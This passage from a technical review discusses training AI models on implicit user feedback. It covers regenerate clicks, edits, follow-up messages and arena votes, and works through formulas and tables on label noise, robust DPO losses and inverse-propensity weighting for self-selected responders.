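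Developers would also need to know what their users read. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) used mouse movements and gaze to predict which of several models' answers people preferred. Both mattered more to the predictions than answer length, which is usually among the strongest cues for a reward model. Some of the mouse signal came from scrolling, since people may not point at a short answer while they read it. A product could use mouse data to drop regenerations in which the user never scrolled through a long new answer.

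In a companion simulation, *Evaluating the Robustness of Learning from Implicit Feedback*, Radlinski and Joachims (2005) made simulated users judge search results less and less reliably, raising the share of wrong preferences from 5% to 48%. The learned ranking improved on the original at every error level, but by less as errors increased. The simulated users misjudged pages at random, so the finding supports learning from labels with random errors but does not cover errors that always favour one kind of text.

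### When the user supplies the better answer

Joachims later developed the idea into a general theory. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, considered a system that proposes something, such as a list of search results, and a user whose behaviour reveals something better. The user's version need not be the best possible. It only has to close some fraction of the gap:

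U(x, ȳ) − U(x, y) ≥ α [U(x, y\*) − U(x, y)] − ξ

Here x is the request, y is the system's proposal, ȳ is the user's version and y\* is the best possible result. U measures usefulness to the user, α is a fraction between 0 and 1, and ξ allows for mistakes. If α is 0.2, there are no mistakes, and the best result is 10 points more useful than the proposal, then the user's version must be at least 2 points more useful than the proposal.

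For a simple linear model of usefulness, the researchers proved that the system's average shortfall from the best possible result after T rounds is at most:

(ξ₁ + … + ξ_T)/(αT) + C/(α√T)

C is a constant that depends on the problem. The second term halves whenever the number of rounds quadruples, so the system learns even though no user ever shows it a perfect result. The first term, the average mistake divided by α, does not shrink with more data if users keep making mistakes at the same rate.

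Shivaswamy and Joachims tested whether real behaviour satisfies the condition, using search data from 16 students. For each query chain, they built a new ranking by moving every result the student had clicked to the top. By five assessors' judgements, the new ranking was better than Google's original in about 60% of cases, worse in about 10% and equal in about 30%. Most ties arose because the student's clicks left the ranking unchanged, and a developer can easily detect and drop those. The method also worked when the researchers reversed Google's top ten results for some students.

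Tucker, Brantley and colleagues applied the theory to writing assistants in *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback* (2024). When a user edits a draft, the edited text becomes the chosen answer, the draft becomes the rejected one, and DPO trains the model on the pair. On three standard tasks, models of up to 13 billion parameters learned faster this way than through conventional preference training, in which the model writes both texts and a person picks one. They did so even when the edits were weak or noisy. In the researchers' account, an editor steers the model towards improvements it would otherwise have to find by trial and error.

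A regeneration lacks this advantage because the model writes the new answer too. In the calculation above, regenerating takes dissatisfied users from the 12.5th percentile of answer quality to the 50th, on average. Users who click out of curiosity gain nothing on average, and a curious user who regenerates an above-average answer should expect a worse one. But edits are rarer than regenerations. Chai Research reported that its users edited only about 3% of responses, and believed they usually did so after several failed regenerations.

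### Retries and replies as training labels

In Chai's 2023 experiments, Irvine and colleagues labelled each response on its own, so they didn't have to pair the old answer with the new one and choose a winner. This method assumes that a regenerate click means the user was dissatisfied with the old answer, without assuming anything about the new one.

Reward models trained on regenerations improved with more data. Training on 1.5 million labelled responses lengthened conversations by 8.6% compared with using no reward model, and training on 12 million lengthened them by 20.6%. A reward model trained on 12 million labels for whether the conversation continued lengthened them by 50.9%, but that comparison favours the continuation label because it is almost the same as the outcome measured, conversation length.

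A 30-day A/B test with new users gave a different picture:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Regeneration rate | Users still active after 30 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user does not regenerate | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

Regeneration labels barely lengthened conversations, but they improved retention about twice as much as continuation labels did. They evidently captured something people cared about in the responses that conversation length didn't measure. The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points, so the combined label's lead over regenerations alone could be chance. The reward model trained on regenerations did not reduce regenerations any more than the one trained on continuation did.

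Response speed affected how long users of Chai's app kept talking. When the researchers added one second of delay, conversations became 3% shorter, and two seconds made them 6% shorter. A developer who treats the end of a conversation as a sign that the last answer was bad will therefore sometimes penalise a good answer for being slow.

Chai measured success by what users did next. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) instead asked people to judge the responses. They took 3.1 million responses from BlenderBot, Meta's public chatbot, and labelled each as good or bad according to the user's next message. For each label they trained a classifier, had BlenderBot write 20 candidate responses, and kept the one the classifier scored highest. Crowdworkers compared these responses with the chatbot's ordinary ones.

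| A response counted as good if | Lead over the baseline | Controversial | Unfriendly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (baseline) | | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| the user replied at all | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| the reply had at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| the reply was joyful and had at least 5 words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

The lead is the percentage of comparisons that the new response won minus the percentage that it lost. Selecting responses for getting any reply brought no improvement and made responses more controversial, possibly because people answer when provoked. This is evidence against the rule that a user who continues after a regeneration prefers the new answer. The content of the user's next message is much better evidence than the fact that they sent one. But a long reply can be a tirade, and responses selected for getting long replies were more often unfriendly.

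### Inferring dissatisfaction from the next message

Many users who dislike an answer type "that's wrong" or rephrase their question instead of clicking anything. Two newer studies trained models on such messages from public chat logs. Neither used regenerate clicks, but both had to solve the same problem of finding a better answer to pair with one the user apparently disliked.

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) used two datasets of conversations, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. WildChat's users received free access to GPT models in return for sharing their chats, and LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from the Chatbot Arena site. The researchers read 109 conversations and marked every message in which the user reacted to the previous answer. In longer conversations, more than half of the later messages contained feedback, most of it negative. Refusals explained little of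 the negative feedback, since they made up less than 3% of responses and were about equally common whether the user's reaction was positive or negative.

Feedback was hard to detect automatically. GPT-4o-mini, with examples in its instructions, found only 36% of the feedback in these conversations, and about four in ten of the messages it flagged contained no feedback. Praise was also an unreliable sign of quality. Users tended to praise the model when it answered inappropriate requests instead of refusing them, and many of the praised answers in LMSYS-Chat-1M came from attempts to get the model to ignore its safety rules.

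The researchers then used an existing reward model to test whether the answer after a complaint was better than the answer before it. When the reward model was given both the request and the complaint, the later answer won 58% of the time in the LMSYS data and 74% in WildChat. These figures are not far from the 72.5% in the calculation above, although here the later answer was a response to the user's complaint. When the reward model was given only the original LMSYS request, the later answer won just 25% of the time. A developer who stores the later answer as the winner must therefore store the complaint as part of the prompt, or the pair will probably have the wrong winner.

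Another comparison suggests that complaints did not mark unusually bad answers. GPT-4o-mini wrote new answers to the original LMSYS requests. The reward model scored these higher than 86% of the answers users had complained about and 88% of answers picked at random. The reward model may misjudge an answer when the user wanted something the request did not convey, but the assistant didn't have that information either.

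The training results were mixed. Training models to favour praised answers and avoid criticised ones lowered the score of Vicuna-7B, a small open model, on WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users. It raised the scores of another model, Mistral-7B, on the shorter questions of MT-Bench. Liu and colleagues also trained both models on answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote, either to requests whose first answer had drawn a complaint or to random requests. On WildBench, training on the random requests gave the higher average score in every comparison, although some differences were tiny. Most of the benefit seems to have come from the stronger model's answers rather than from knowing where users were unhappy.

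In *DRIFT*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) got better results without using a stronger model to write the answers. They used a version of WildChat in which GPT-4 had labelled users' reactions. Of 88,920 conversations, about 12% showed dissatisfaction and 5% showed satisfaction. Only 491 had a user who went from dissatisfied to satisfied after the assistant revised its answer. Each of these gives a natural preference pair, with evidence about both answers.

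Their method first trains the model on those 491 pairs. It then uses each disliked answer from the log as the rejected text and has the current model write the chosen one, given the user's complaint and an instruction to improve. DPO trains the model on these pairs, and the improved model writes new chosen answers for the next round. In methods where the model writes both texts, the two become more alike, which weakens those methods. This method avoids that problem because the rejected texts stay fixed while the chosen ones improve.

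The researchers tested this on two sizes of the open model Qwen2.5. The table gives scores after two rounds using all the dissatisfied conversations. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge model prefers the tested model's answers over a reference model's, and its length-controlled version corrects for the judge's preference for long answers.

| Model | Training | WildBench | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
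| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7B | None | 48.7 | 37.7% | 39.7% |
| 7B | 491 natural pairs | 49.1 | 42.7% | 42.1% |
| 7B | DRIFT | 51.7 | 46.6% | 42.7% |
| 14B | None | 55.1 | 36.7% | 43.6% |
| 14B | 491 natural pairs | 54.9 | 40.3% | 45.8% |
| 14B | DRIFT | 58.3 | 45.3% | 44.9% |

DRIFT improved both models on WildBench, where the natural pairs alone did almost nothing. On AlpacaEval 2, however, correcting for length removes much of the gain. The 491 natural pairs account for most of the smaller model's remaining gain, and the larger model did slightly better with those pairs alone than with DRIFT. On that benchmark, a few hundred sequences in which a user rejected one answer and approved the next helped a good deal compared with more than ten thousand in which the user only complained.

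The rejected answers also came from older GPT models and the chosen ones from Qwen2.5 itself, so the two answers in each pair differ in more than whether they satisfied the user. Retraining with randomly chosen old answers on the rejected side, as Liu and colleagues did for their own method, would show how much the complaints contributed.

The same method would work for silent regenerations. A developer could keep the old answer as the rejected text, discard the new one, and have an improved model write a replacement. The label would no longer depend on whether the user read the new answer or liked it. But a click contains no complaint for the model to work from. And if the user was only curious, the developer would be training the assistant away from an answer the user hadn't disliked.

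## Wrong labels and what they do to the learned score

A side-by-side choice takes less guesswork to interpret than a regenerate click, because the user sees both answers and picks one. But the recorded winner can still differ from the answer the user would choose after comparing them carefully. Such errors are called label noise. The harm they do depends on how common they are and, even more, on whether they favour one kind of answer.

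### Clicks without a preference

Some users click only to dismiss the question. One ChatGPT user picked an answer at random when short of time, and that choice was recorded the same way as one made after comparing the two answers. In other cases the answers barely differ. The user who started the thread *Stupid Feature* posted a screenshot of two answers that were practically identical, except that one began with a capital letter. Someone who replied found the choice so awkward that they reloaded the page and regenerated the answer, and once hit the message limit.

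Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*. More than a third of the votes had no winner, even though the voters had come to the site to compare models. They called 18.7% of the contests a tie and said both answers were bad in another 17.0%. When voters did pick a winner and the two models' ratings differed by at least 20 points, the higher-rated model won about 67% of the time.

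If the site had forced everyone to choose, and the people without a winner had picked at random, the stronger model's share of wins would have fallen to about 61%. Counting each of those votes as half a win for each model gives the same average. Without a tie button, though, the developer can't tell the random picks from real preferences and so can't leave them out. A "both are bad" button also records that the assistant needed a different answer, which a forced choice can't do.

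*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied three arena datasets in which 30–40% of contests were draws. Chatbot Arena's method counted a draw as both a win and a loss, which pulled the two models' ratings together. The ratings predicted later votes slightly better when the researchers ignored draws in updating them. Draws were more common on very easy questions and on questions with an objective answer, and had little to do with how close the models' ratings were. A tie is therefore weak evidence that two models are equally good in general, but a reward model scores answers to a particular prompt, and for that purpose a tie is still good evidence that the two answers deserve similar scores.

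Some labelling projects leave out the tie option on purpose. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) made annotators pick a side unless neither answer was valid, so that they would look harder for small differences. Most pairs had at least three judgements, so the researchers could find the doubtful cases afterwards, which a product that collects one click per pair can't do. They dropped the 22% of pairs whose ratings averaged out to no preference and another 10% whose ratings were too far apart.

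### How often people agree

InstructGPT's contractors agreed on the better answer about 73% of the time, but agreement varies widely with the task and with how researchers count ties. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judging which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed on 56% of pairs, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), which compared research ideas and allowed ties, two people gave the same verdict on 44% of pairs and named opposite winners on 10%, while in the rest one person picked a winner and the other called a tie.

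Expertise does not remove the disagreement. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) examined a dataset in which two experts and two crowdworkers judged each pair. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the pairs. When the members of each group agreed with each other, the experts and the crowdworkers still chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Jha attributes this to differences between the groups, but independent mistakes could produce the same figure if each person chose wrongly about 18% of the time, leaving ties aside.

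Researchers can separate mistakes from differences in taste by asking the same person twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Ten of them returned three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The figure was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

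Suppose each person has a fixed preference and picks the wrong answer with probability e, independently each time. The two choices match if both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability (1 − e)² + e². Setting this equal to 0.68 gives e = 0.2. With so few pairs, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.3, and some people may really have changed their minds. The participants were also paid and had to pass attention checks. The researchers discarded 151 of the 972 main judgements for incomplete pairs, failed checks or other abnormal behaviour. A product team would need to build such checks into its choice screen to get the same protection.

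People's relative choices seem stable over longer periods. When Chen and colleagues followed pairs of models that had not changed, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. But in 2024, when most people voted, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes did not change. This favours side-by-side choices over regenerations and thumbs ratings, which depend on what each user considers good enough at the time.

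### Careless and false votes

*Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) tested how much careless voting would change an arena's ranking. The researchers replaced some of 55,000 Chatbot Arena votes with random ones and recomputed the ranks of three models. With 10% random votes, one model rose from 39th to 34th, another fell from 36th to 41st, and the third stayed at 21st. The researchers had no way to estimate how many real votes are careless.

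Random votes favour no model, so the shifts probably reflect how close these models were to their neighbours. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) shows that when models are close, removing 0.003% of the votes could change which one came top. A company that compares two versions of its assistant in this way could launch the worse one by chance, but the mistake would do little harm if the versions were that similar.

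Deliberately false votes do more damage than random errors because they all push in the same direction. When Zhao and colleagues made 10% of the votes favour a chosen model, each of the three models they tested this on rose at least four places. In a product, capping how much each user's choices count would limit such effects.

Filtering out careless votes is difficult because careful people also disagree. Zhao and colleagues gave four motivated computer science students unlimited time to rate answers to open-ended questions on qualities such as organisation and reasoning. The students' agreement never exceeded 0.27 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A voter who disagrees with the majority may therefore be careless or may have different taste. The researchers suggest comparing each user's overall ranking of models with other people's, which requires many votes per user, or asking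 voters to explain their choices.

### Secretly swapped choices

An explanation is weaker evidence of a careful choice than it seems. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested people for choice blindness, the failure to notice that someone has swapped one's choice. Fifty paid participants each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. For four pairs, Wu used the next page to show them the answer they had rejected, tell them they had chosen it and ask why.

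Participants did not object in 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 never objected. Their explanations for the swapped answers were as long as those for their real choices and took as long to write. One person had chosen a reasonable account of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other answer, which described Lucifer as a planet, they praised it as "specific and accurate".

This does not mean that 91% of choices are wrong. Participants chose with both answers in view, but could no longer see their real choice when they wrote the explanation. Although 40% showed some awareness of the swaps, nine of them revealed it only in a questionnaire at the end. The questions also weren't their own, and a user asking about their own medication may remember the answers better. Still, developers would probably catch few wrong clicks by asking users to confirm or explain their choices.

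### What random flips do to the score

Let p be the share of careful comparisons in which answer A would beat answer B, and let e be the flip rate, the chance that the record names the wrong winner. A appears as the winner if it won and the record is right, or if it lost and the record is wrong:

observed win rate = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p)

If A's score is 1 higher than B's, p is 0.73. With the e of 0.2 estimated from the repeated judgements, the observed win rate is 0.8 × 0.73 + 0.2 × 0.27 = 0.64. The Bradley–Terry model converts a win rate q into a score gap of ln(q/(1 − q)), which is about 0.57 here instead of 1. A user who clicks at random is right half the time, so e would be 0.2 if 40% of users clicked at random and the rest chose carefully.

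Rearranging the formula shows what happens to A's lead over an even split:

observed win rate − 1/2 = (1 − 2e)(p − 1/2)

At e = 0.2, A's lead over an even split shrinks from 23 percentage points to 14. Sampling error falls only with the square root of the number of pairs, so the developer needs 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many pairs, or about 2.8 times, to measure the smaller lead equally well. For example, it takes about 19 accurate choices to put A's share two standard errors above an even split, or 53 choices with these flips.

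| Flip rate e | Observed win rate when the true gap is 1 | Gap inferred when the true gap is 1 | Gap inferred when the true gap is 3 | Pairs needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 73% | 1.00 | 3.00 | 1× |
| 0.1 | 68% | 0.78 | 1.83 | 1.6× |
| 0.2 | 64% | 0.57 | 1.22 | 2.8× |
| 0.3 | 59% | 0.37 | 0.76 | 6.3× |
| 0.4 | 55% | 0.19 | 0.37 | 25× |

When e is below one half, 1 − 2e is positive, and the better answer in each pair is still preferred most of the time. At one half, the choices contain no information about which answer is better, and above one half, the order reverses.

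Flips shrink large gaps between scores by a larger factor than small ones. At e = 0.2, even an answer that everyone would prefer on a careful comparison wins only 80% of the records, so no inferred gap can exceed 1.39. The scores therefore understate how much worse a dangerous answer is than a clumsy one. The trained assistant depends on the scores only through r/β, so a developer could make up for halved scores by halving β, the weight of the penalty, but changing β can't correct uneven shrinkage.

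The shrunken gaps are also inconsistent with each other. If A is 1 above B and B is 2 above C, the inferred gaps are 0.57 and 0.99, which add up to 1.56, but comparing A with C directly gives 1.22. A reward model cannot fit all three gaps exactly, and the resulting errors can put two nearly equal answers in the wrong order if users rarely compared them directly.

### When the errors depend on the answers

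The order can be much less accurate when users make one kind of mistake more often than the other. Suppose A is better but longer, and a careful comparison would favour it 73% of the time. Many users are in a hurry, so they click B in 40% of the cases where a careful comparison would favour A, but click A in only 5% of the cases where it would favour B. A's observed win rate is then 0.6 × 0.73 + 0.05 × 0.27 = 0.45, which puts B ahead of A.

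B now ranks above A, although only 31% of the records are wrong. More data would increase the reward model's confidence in the wrong order. Repeating the question would not expose the problem if the same users favoured the shorter answer each time, because their choices would look consistent. Screen layout and the appeal of pleasing answers can cause such errors.

### Tests with deliberately corrupted labels

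Wu also trained reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons after swapping the winner and loser in a random share of them. Swapping about 16% halved the average score gap for a small model, while halving it for a model with 2 billion parameters took about 33%. The formula above predicts halving at about 23% for a true gap of 1. With 10% of the labels swapped, accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. Accuracy depends on which answer scores higher, not on the size of the gap, so a developer who monitored only accuracy could miss the shrinking gap.

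As the share of wrong labels grew, the scores correlated more strongly with answer length. Wu then used the small reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers. The reward model trained with half the labels swapped picked no better than chance, but the scores of its picks kept rising as it had more answers to choose from.

The effect also depended on which labels were wrong. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps reversed the small model's ranking of 40% of the test pairs, while swapping those on the 30% with the largest gaps reversed 23%. This test was harsher than real indifference because Wu reversed every selected label, while an indifferent user would get half of them right. But the repeated judgements suggest that people do make more mistakes on close pairs, so an average flip rate can understate the harm.

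How quickly accuracy falls with e depends on how well the model can separate the cases, as Im and Li show in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025). They analysed DPO and related methods in a simplified setting with two groups of prompts, where the preferred answer for one group is the rejected answer for the other. If the model's internal representations of the two groups form tight clusters that are far apart, and there are enough examples, errors on new prompts stay near zero until e is close to one half. If the clusters overlap, accuracy starts to fall at a much lower e, and as e nears one half it declines almost linearly to chance. With overlapping clusters, the number of pairs needed grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2e)², the factor derived above.

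Im and Li found the same pattern when they trained the open model Llama-3.1-8B on judgements about two traits. Accuracy held up better for the trait whose examples were further apart in the model's representations. They also studied a second kind of noise, in which people are less certain about close pairs than about clear ones:

P(A beats B) = σ((r_A − r_B)/ω)

With ω at 2, a score gap of 1 produces a 62% win rate instead of 73%. Unlike random flips, this noise divides every gap by the same number, so the gaps remain additive. The analysis doesn't estimate or correct for e, but it suggests that a developer should measure how well the model separates preferred from rejected answers before deciding whether noisy clicks are safe to train on.

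### Correcting for wrong labels

The simplest correction is label smoothing, which assumes in advance that a share e of the labels is wrong. Write L(w, l) for the ordinary DPO loss on a chosen answer w and a rejected answer l, and L(l, w) for the same loss with the two exchanged. The smoothed loss is:

loss = (1 − e) L(w, l) + e L(l, w)

With e at 0.2, the loss on a single record is lowest when the model gives the chosen answer an 80% chance of winning. This keeps the model from becoming overconfident about any one click, but it does not undo the effect of flips. In the worked example, smoothing shrinks the inferred gap a second time, from 0.57 to 0.34.

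Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the second term instead of adding it:

loss = [(1 − e) L(w, l) − e L(l, w)] / (1 − 2e)

This equals the ordinary loss on correct labels when averaged over random flips, so with enough data the inferred gap returns to 1. The developer still needs about 2.8 times as many pairs at e = 0.2. The researchers tested the method on a small model that learned to write positive film reviews, with 40% of the labels flipped. Its reviews averaged 0.88 on a positivity scale from 0 to 1 after ordinary DPO, 0.83 with label smoothing and 0.99 with the robust loss, the same as with correct labels.

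Ordinary DPO makes smaller and smaller changes once the model clearly favours the chosen answer. The robust loss adds a constant e/(1 − 2e) to the weight of every update (1/3 at e = 0.2), so it keeps widening the gap between the two answers, even on pairs with the wrong label. This drawback makes it important to stop training in time.

Both methods need a value for e and assume it is the same for every pair. Chowdhury and colleagues treat e as known in their proofs. In practice, they suggest choosing it by cross-validation, which means trying several values and keeping the one that works best on held-out data. If the held-out data come from the same clicks, they contain the same errors, so a small set of carefully judged pairs would be better for choosing e.

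Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimate a separate flip rate for each pair. If p is the model's predicted chance that the recorded winner is better, and e_x is the flip rate for that pair, their loss is:

loss = −log[(1 − e_x) p + e_x (1 − p)]

A small separate model predicts e_x from the lengths of the answers, how predictable their wording is and the gap between their scores. The researchers alternate between training this model and training the assistant, so the developer doesn't have to supply an error rate. If e_x is one half, the pair has no effect on training. If e_x is higher, the assistant learns to prefer the answer the user didn't click.

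That last feature is risky because a click that looks like a mistake may reflect an unusual but real preference. The method also gives a pair the same flip rate whichever answer the user picked, so it can learn that people make more mistakes on long answers, but not that hurried users wrongly favour the shorter answer.

A tie button keeps some noise out of the data. A developer can drop the ties or train on them with the loss ½L(A, B) + ½L(B, A), which is lowest when the two answers have equal scores. Neither approach requires a value for e, though both depend on users pressing the button when they have no preference. It also helps to ask how strong each preference is. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, multiplying each pair's loss by the strength of the preference, from 1 to 3, raised a reward model's score on a standard benchmark from 91.5% to 92.7%.

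A reward model can also learn how uncertain each score is. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Clicks to Preference*, did this at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, with clicks on follow-up questions that a chatbot suggested to its users. Their reward model gives each suggestion an average score μ and a spread s, and predicts:

P(A beats B) = σ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(1 + π(s_A² + s_B²)/8))

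If the averages differ by 1, A should win 73% of the time when both spreads are 0, 68% when both are 1 and 62% when both are 2. The model learns the spreads from the clicks without needing a value for e, although an extra term in the loss keeps the spreads close to 1. When the researchers trained the chatbot with these scores, they subtracted the spread from the reward so that the chatbot favoured suggestions with high and fairly certain scores.

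The complete system increased the rate of clicks on suggestions by 34% in live A/B tests. The uncertain scores were only one of several changes, and the researchers did not apply the method to users' choices between answers. The spread also measures only inconsistency. If most users make the same mistake, their clicks agree, and the reward model can learn the wrong score with a small spread.

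## Who answers, and whose preferences are missing

Even accurate clicks can mislead a developer, because they record only the preferences of the people who clicked. The data have a self-selection problem if those people, or the conversations in which they clicked, differ from the rest. Self-selection changes the outcome only when users who respond more often also prefer different answers.

### Where users drop out

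A user's choice between two answers has to pass several stages before it can influence training:

1. The account must permit training, which usually rules out business customers and people who have opted out.
2. The product must show the user two answers. ChatGPT and Google AI Studio do this only occasionally, and neither company appears to explain how it selects the users or prompts.
3. The user must choose an answer instead of skipping the question.
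4. The developer must keep the record when cleaning the data.

A regeneration doesn't need the second stage, because any user can ask for another answer. But many dissatisfied users never do, so regenerations also come from a particular group of users.

Response rates vary widely between products. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) followed 372 Google software engineers for nine weeks as they used an assistant in the company's code editor that let them rate its answers. They rated 0.6% of turns, and only 2% of conversations contained a rating. A language model detected pleasure or annoyance in the engineers' own messages in about 8% of turns, and about seven times as many of these were negative as positive. The ratings therefore missed most of the dissatisfaction. The study included only people who had made more than ten requests, the median, so these rates leave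 out the less active half of users.

People respond more often on sites built for comparing models. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, analysed conversations from compar:IA, an arena the French government runs to collect votes on models. Visitors cast a final vote in only 36% of conversations and reacted to at least one message in 13%.

| Product | Response | How often |
| --- | --- | --- |
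| Meta AI | Love reaction | About 0.1% of answers |
| Google's coding assistant | Thumbs up or down | 0.6% of turns |
| Chai | Rating | About 1% of responses |
| Chai | Regeneration | About 20% of responses |
| compar:IA | Final vote | 36% of conversations |

A conversation gives users several chances to respond, so the last figure isn't directly comparable with the others. None of the figures covers the two-answer screen in a general assistant, and OpenAI and Google do not appear to publish response rates for it.

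Data cleaning removes more records. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) began with 641,277 turns from compar:IA and kept 137,293 votes after dropping ties, turns without a vote and conversations in other languages. The site also withholds about 5% of conversations from its public data because a language model detected personal information in them. A user who mentions taking lisinopril might lose their vote this way, so the filter could selectively remove conversations in which a personal detail changes the right answer.

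### How responders differ

A small group of people casts many of the votes. Chen and colleagues' Chatbot Arena study counted 491,867 voter identifiers. The most active 1% cast 22% of the votes on unchanged models, and the 6% who voted over a period of at least a month cast 29%. These identifiers came from network addresses, so a whole school could count as one voter, and a person using several networks could count as several.

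In the same month, people who had already voted at least ten times were also 2.6 percentage points more likely to reject both answers. But dropping the most active 1% of voters barely changed the study's main trend, so a concentration of votes does not always distort the result.

Dissatisfied users may also leave. In Google's data, engineers whose messages were more negative during one four-week period were slightly less likely to use the assistant in the next (a correlation of 0.15). Over time, a larger share of the votes could come from people who already like the product.

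Some conversations prompt more feedback than others. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Claude, cautions that its thumbs ratings may over-represent exchanges that were very helpful or very bad. Which prompts draw praise also depends on the site. WildChat's users mostly wanted help with tasks, while LMSYS-Chat-1M's came to test models. When Liu and colleagues scored prompts for quality, the ones that led to praise had the highest average score in WildChat and the lowest in LMSYS. They also found feedback in more than half of later messages, but this is not a response rate for ordinary use, because their LMSYS conversations came from a set that other researchers had already labelled for feedback.

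On compar:IA, science, technology and education make up about 32% of prompt topics, and health 3%. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (*compar:IA*, 2026) link this to the site's use in schools. They also think people avoid asking about confidential work because the site may publish their prompts.

About 89% of compar:IA's prompts are in French, compared with about 1.5% of the conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M. The sites behind the two datasets use similar voting screens but attract very different people.

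There is good evidence that preferences between models vary by group, especially by age. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, paid 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to compare 28 models. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. One Mistral model came second among Britons aged 18 to 34 and tenth among those aged 55 and over. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, since many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate. Still, an arena used mainly by students could produce a different ranking from one used mainly by older people.

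### How unequal response rates reverse a result

Suppose an assistant asks 1,000 users to choose between a short answer and a chatty one. 900 are casual users, 60% of whom prefer the short answer. The other 100 are heavy users, 80% of whom prefer the chatty one. Casual users respond 1% of the time and heavy users 20%. All these figures are assumed.

| | Casual users | Heavy users | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
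| Users | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Prefer the short answer | 540 | 20 | 560 (56%) |
| Expected votes for short | 5.4 | 4 | 9.4 (32%) |
| Expected votes for chatty | 3.6 | 16 | 19.6 (68%) |
| Weight of each vote | 100 | 5 | |
| Weighted votes for short | 540 | 20 | 560 (56%) |
| Weighted votes for chatty | 360 | 80 | 440 (44%) |

Most users prefer the short answer to the chatty one, but it gets less than a third of the votes. Heavy users, most of whom prefer the chatty answer, are 10% of users but cast 69% of the votes. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these votes would score the short answer 0.73 below the chatty one, whereas counting every user equally would put it 0.24 above. Collecting more votes at the same response rates would not correct this error.

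The weights in the table correct this. A casual user has a 1 in 100 chance of voting, so each casual vote stands for 100 users. Each heavy vote stands for five. This method is called inverse-propensity weighting, where the propensity is the chance of responding:

share preferring short = Σ(vᵢ/pᵢ) / Σ(1/pᵢ)

Here vᵢ is 1 if vote i favours the short answer and 0 if it favours the chatty one, and pᵢ is the response rate of that voter's group. To use the same correction in training, a developer would multiply the loss on each preference pair by 1/pᵢ. The developer of a product can estimate pᵢ because it can see which users were shown the question and ignored it. Chatbot Arena's public log can't be used to estimate pᵢ, since every record in it contains a vote.

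Weighting makes the estimate less precise because a few casual votes decide most of the result. By the usual formula, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each vote, the 29 expected votes carry about as much information as 11 equally weighted ones.

The developer also has to decide whether to give equal weight to each user or to each conversation. If each heavy user sees ten comparisons and each casual user sees one, the short answer's share of the votes falls to 22%. Correcting only for response rates raises it to 39%, the share of comparisons in which the user would prefer the short answer. To recover the 56% of users who prefer it, the developer must also divide each vote's weight by the number of comparisons that user saw. Either target can be reasonable, but unweighted votes don't estimate either one.

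### When weighting fails

The correction assumes that voters and non-voters within each group have the same preferences. Suppose instead that casual users still answer 1% of the time overall, but those who like the chatty answer are twice as likely to vote as those who like the short one. The group's response rate doesn't reveal this difference, so the weights don't change. But the short answer gets 43% of casual votes instead of 60%, and its weighted total is 41% instead of 56%.

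compar:IA provides a real example of responses that depend on the answer. In spring 2026, it began reusing some stored answers to save money, and a random draw decided when. A stored answer appeared almost at once, while a new one appeared gradually. According to *Worth the Wait?*, stored answers received 62% fewer thumbs-up and 86% more thumbs-down than new answers from the same model to the same prompt. An average rating rate for each prompt could not correct for this, because the decision to rate depended on the answer itself. The share of conversations that ended in a final vote hardly changed.

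Similar voting rates don't guarantee that the same kinds of people voted, so the researchers also calculated a range for the effect. They assumed that a stored answer didn't make some visitors more likely to vote and others less likely. They then removed the surplus voters from the group that voted more, first assuming that all of them had favoured the stored answer and then that none had. The stored answer's chance of winning fell by between 29 and 40 percentage points.

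If a group never responds, its response propensity is zero and weighting can't correct for its absence. If the 900 casual users in the example never voted, the short answer would get 20% of the votes. The share of all users who prefer it could be anywhere from 2% to 92%, depending on what the casual users prefer.

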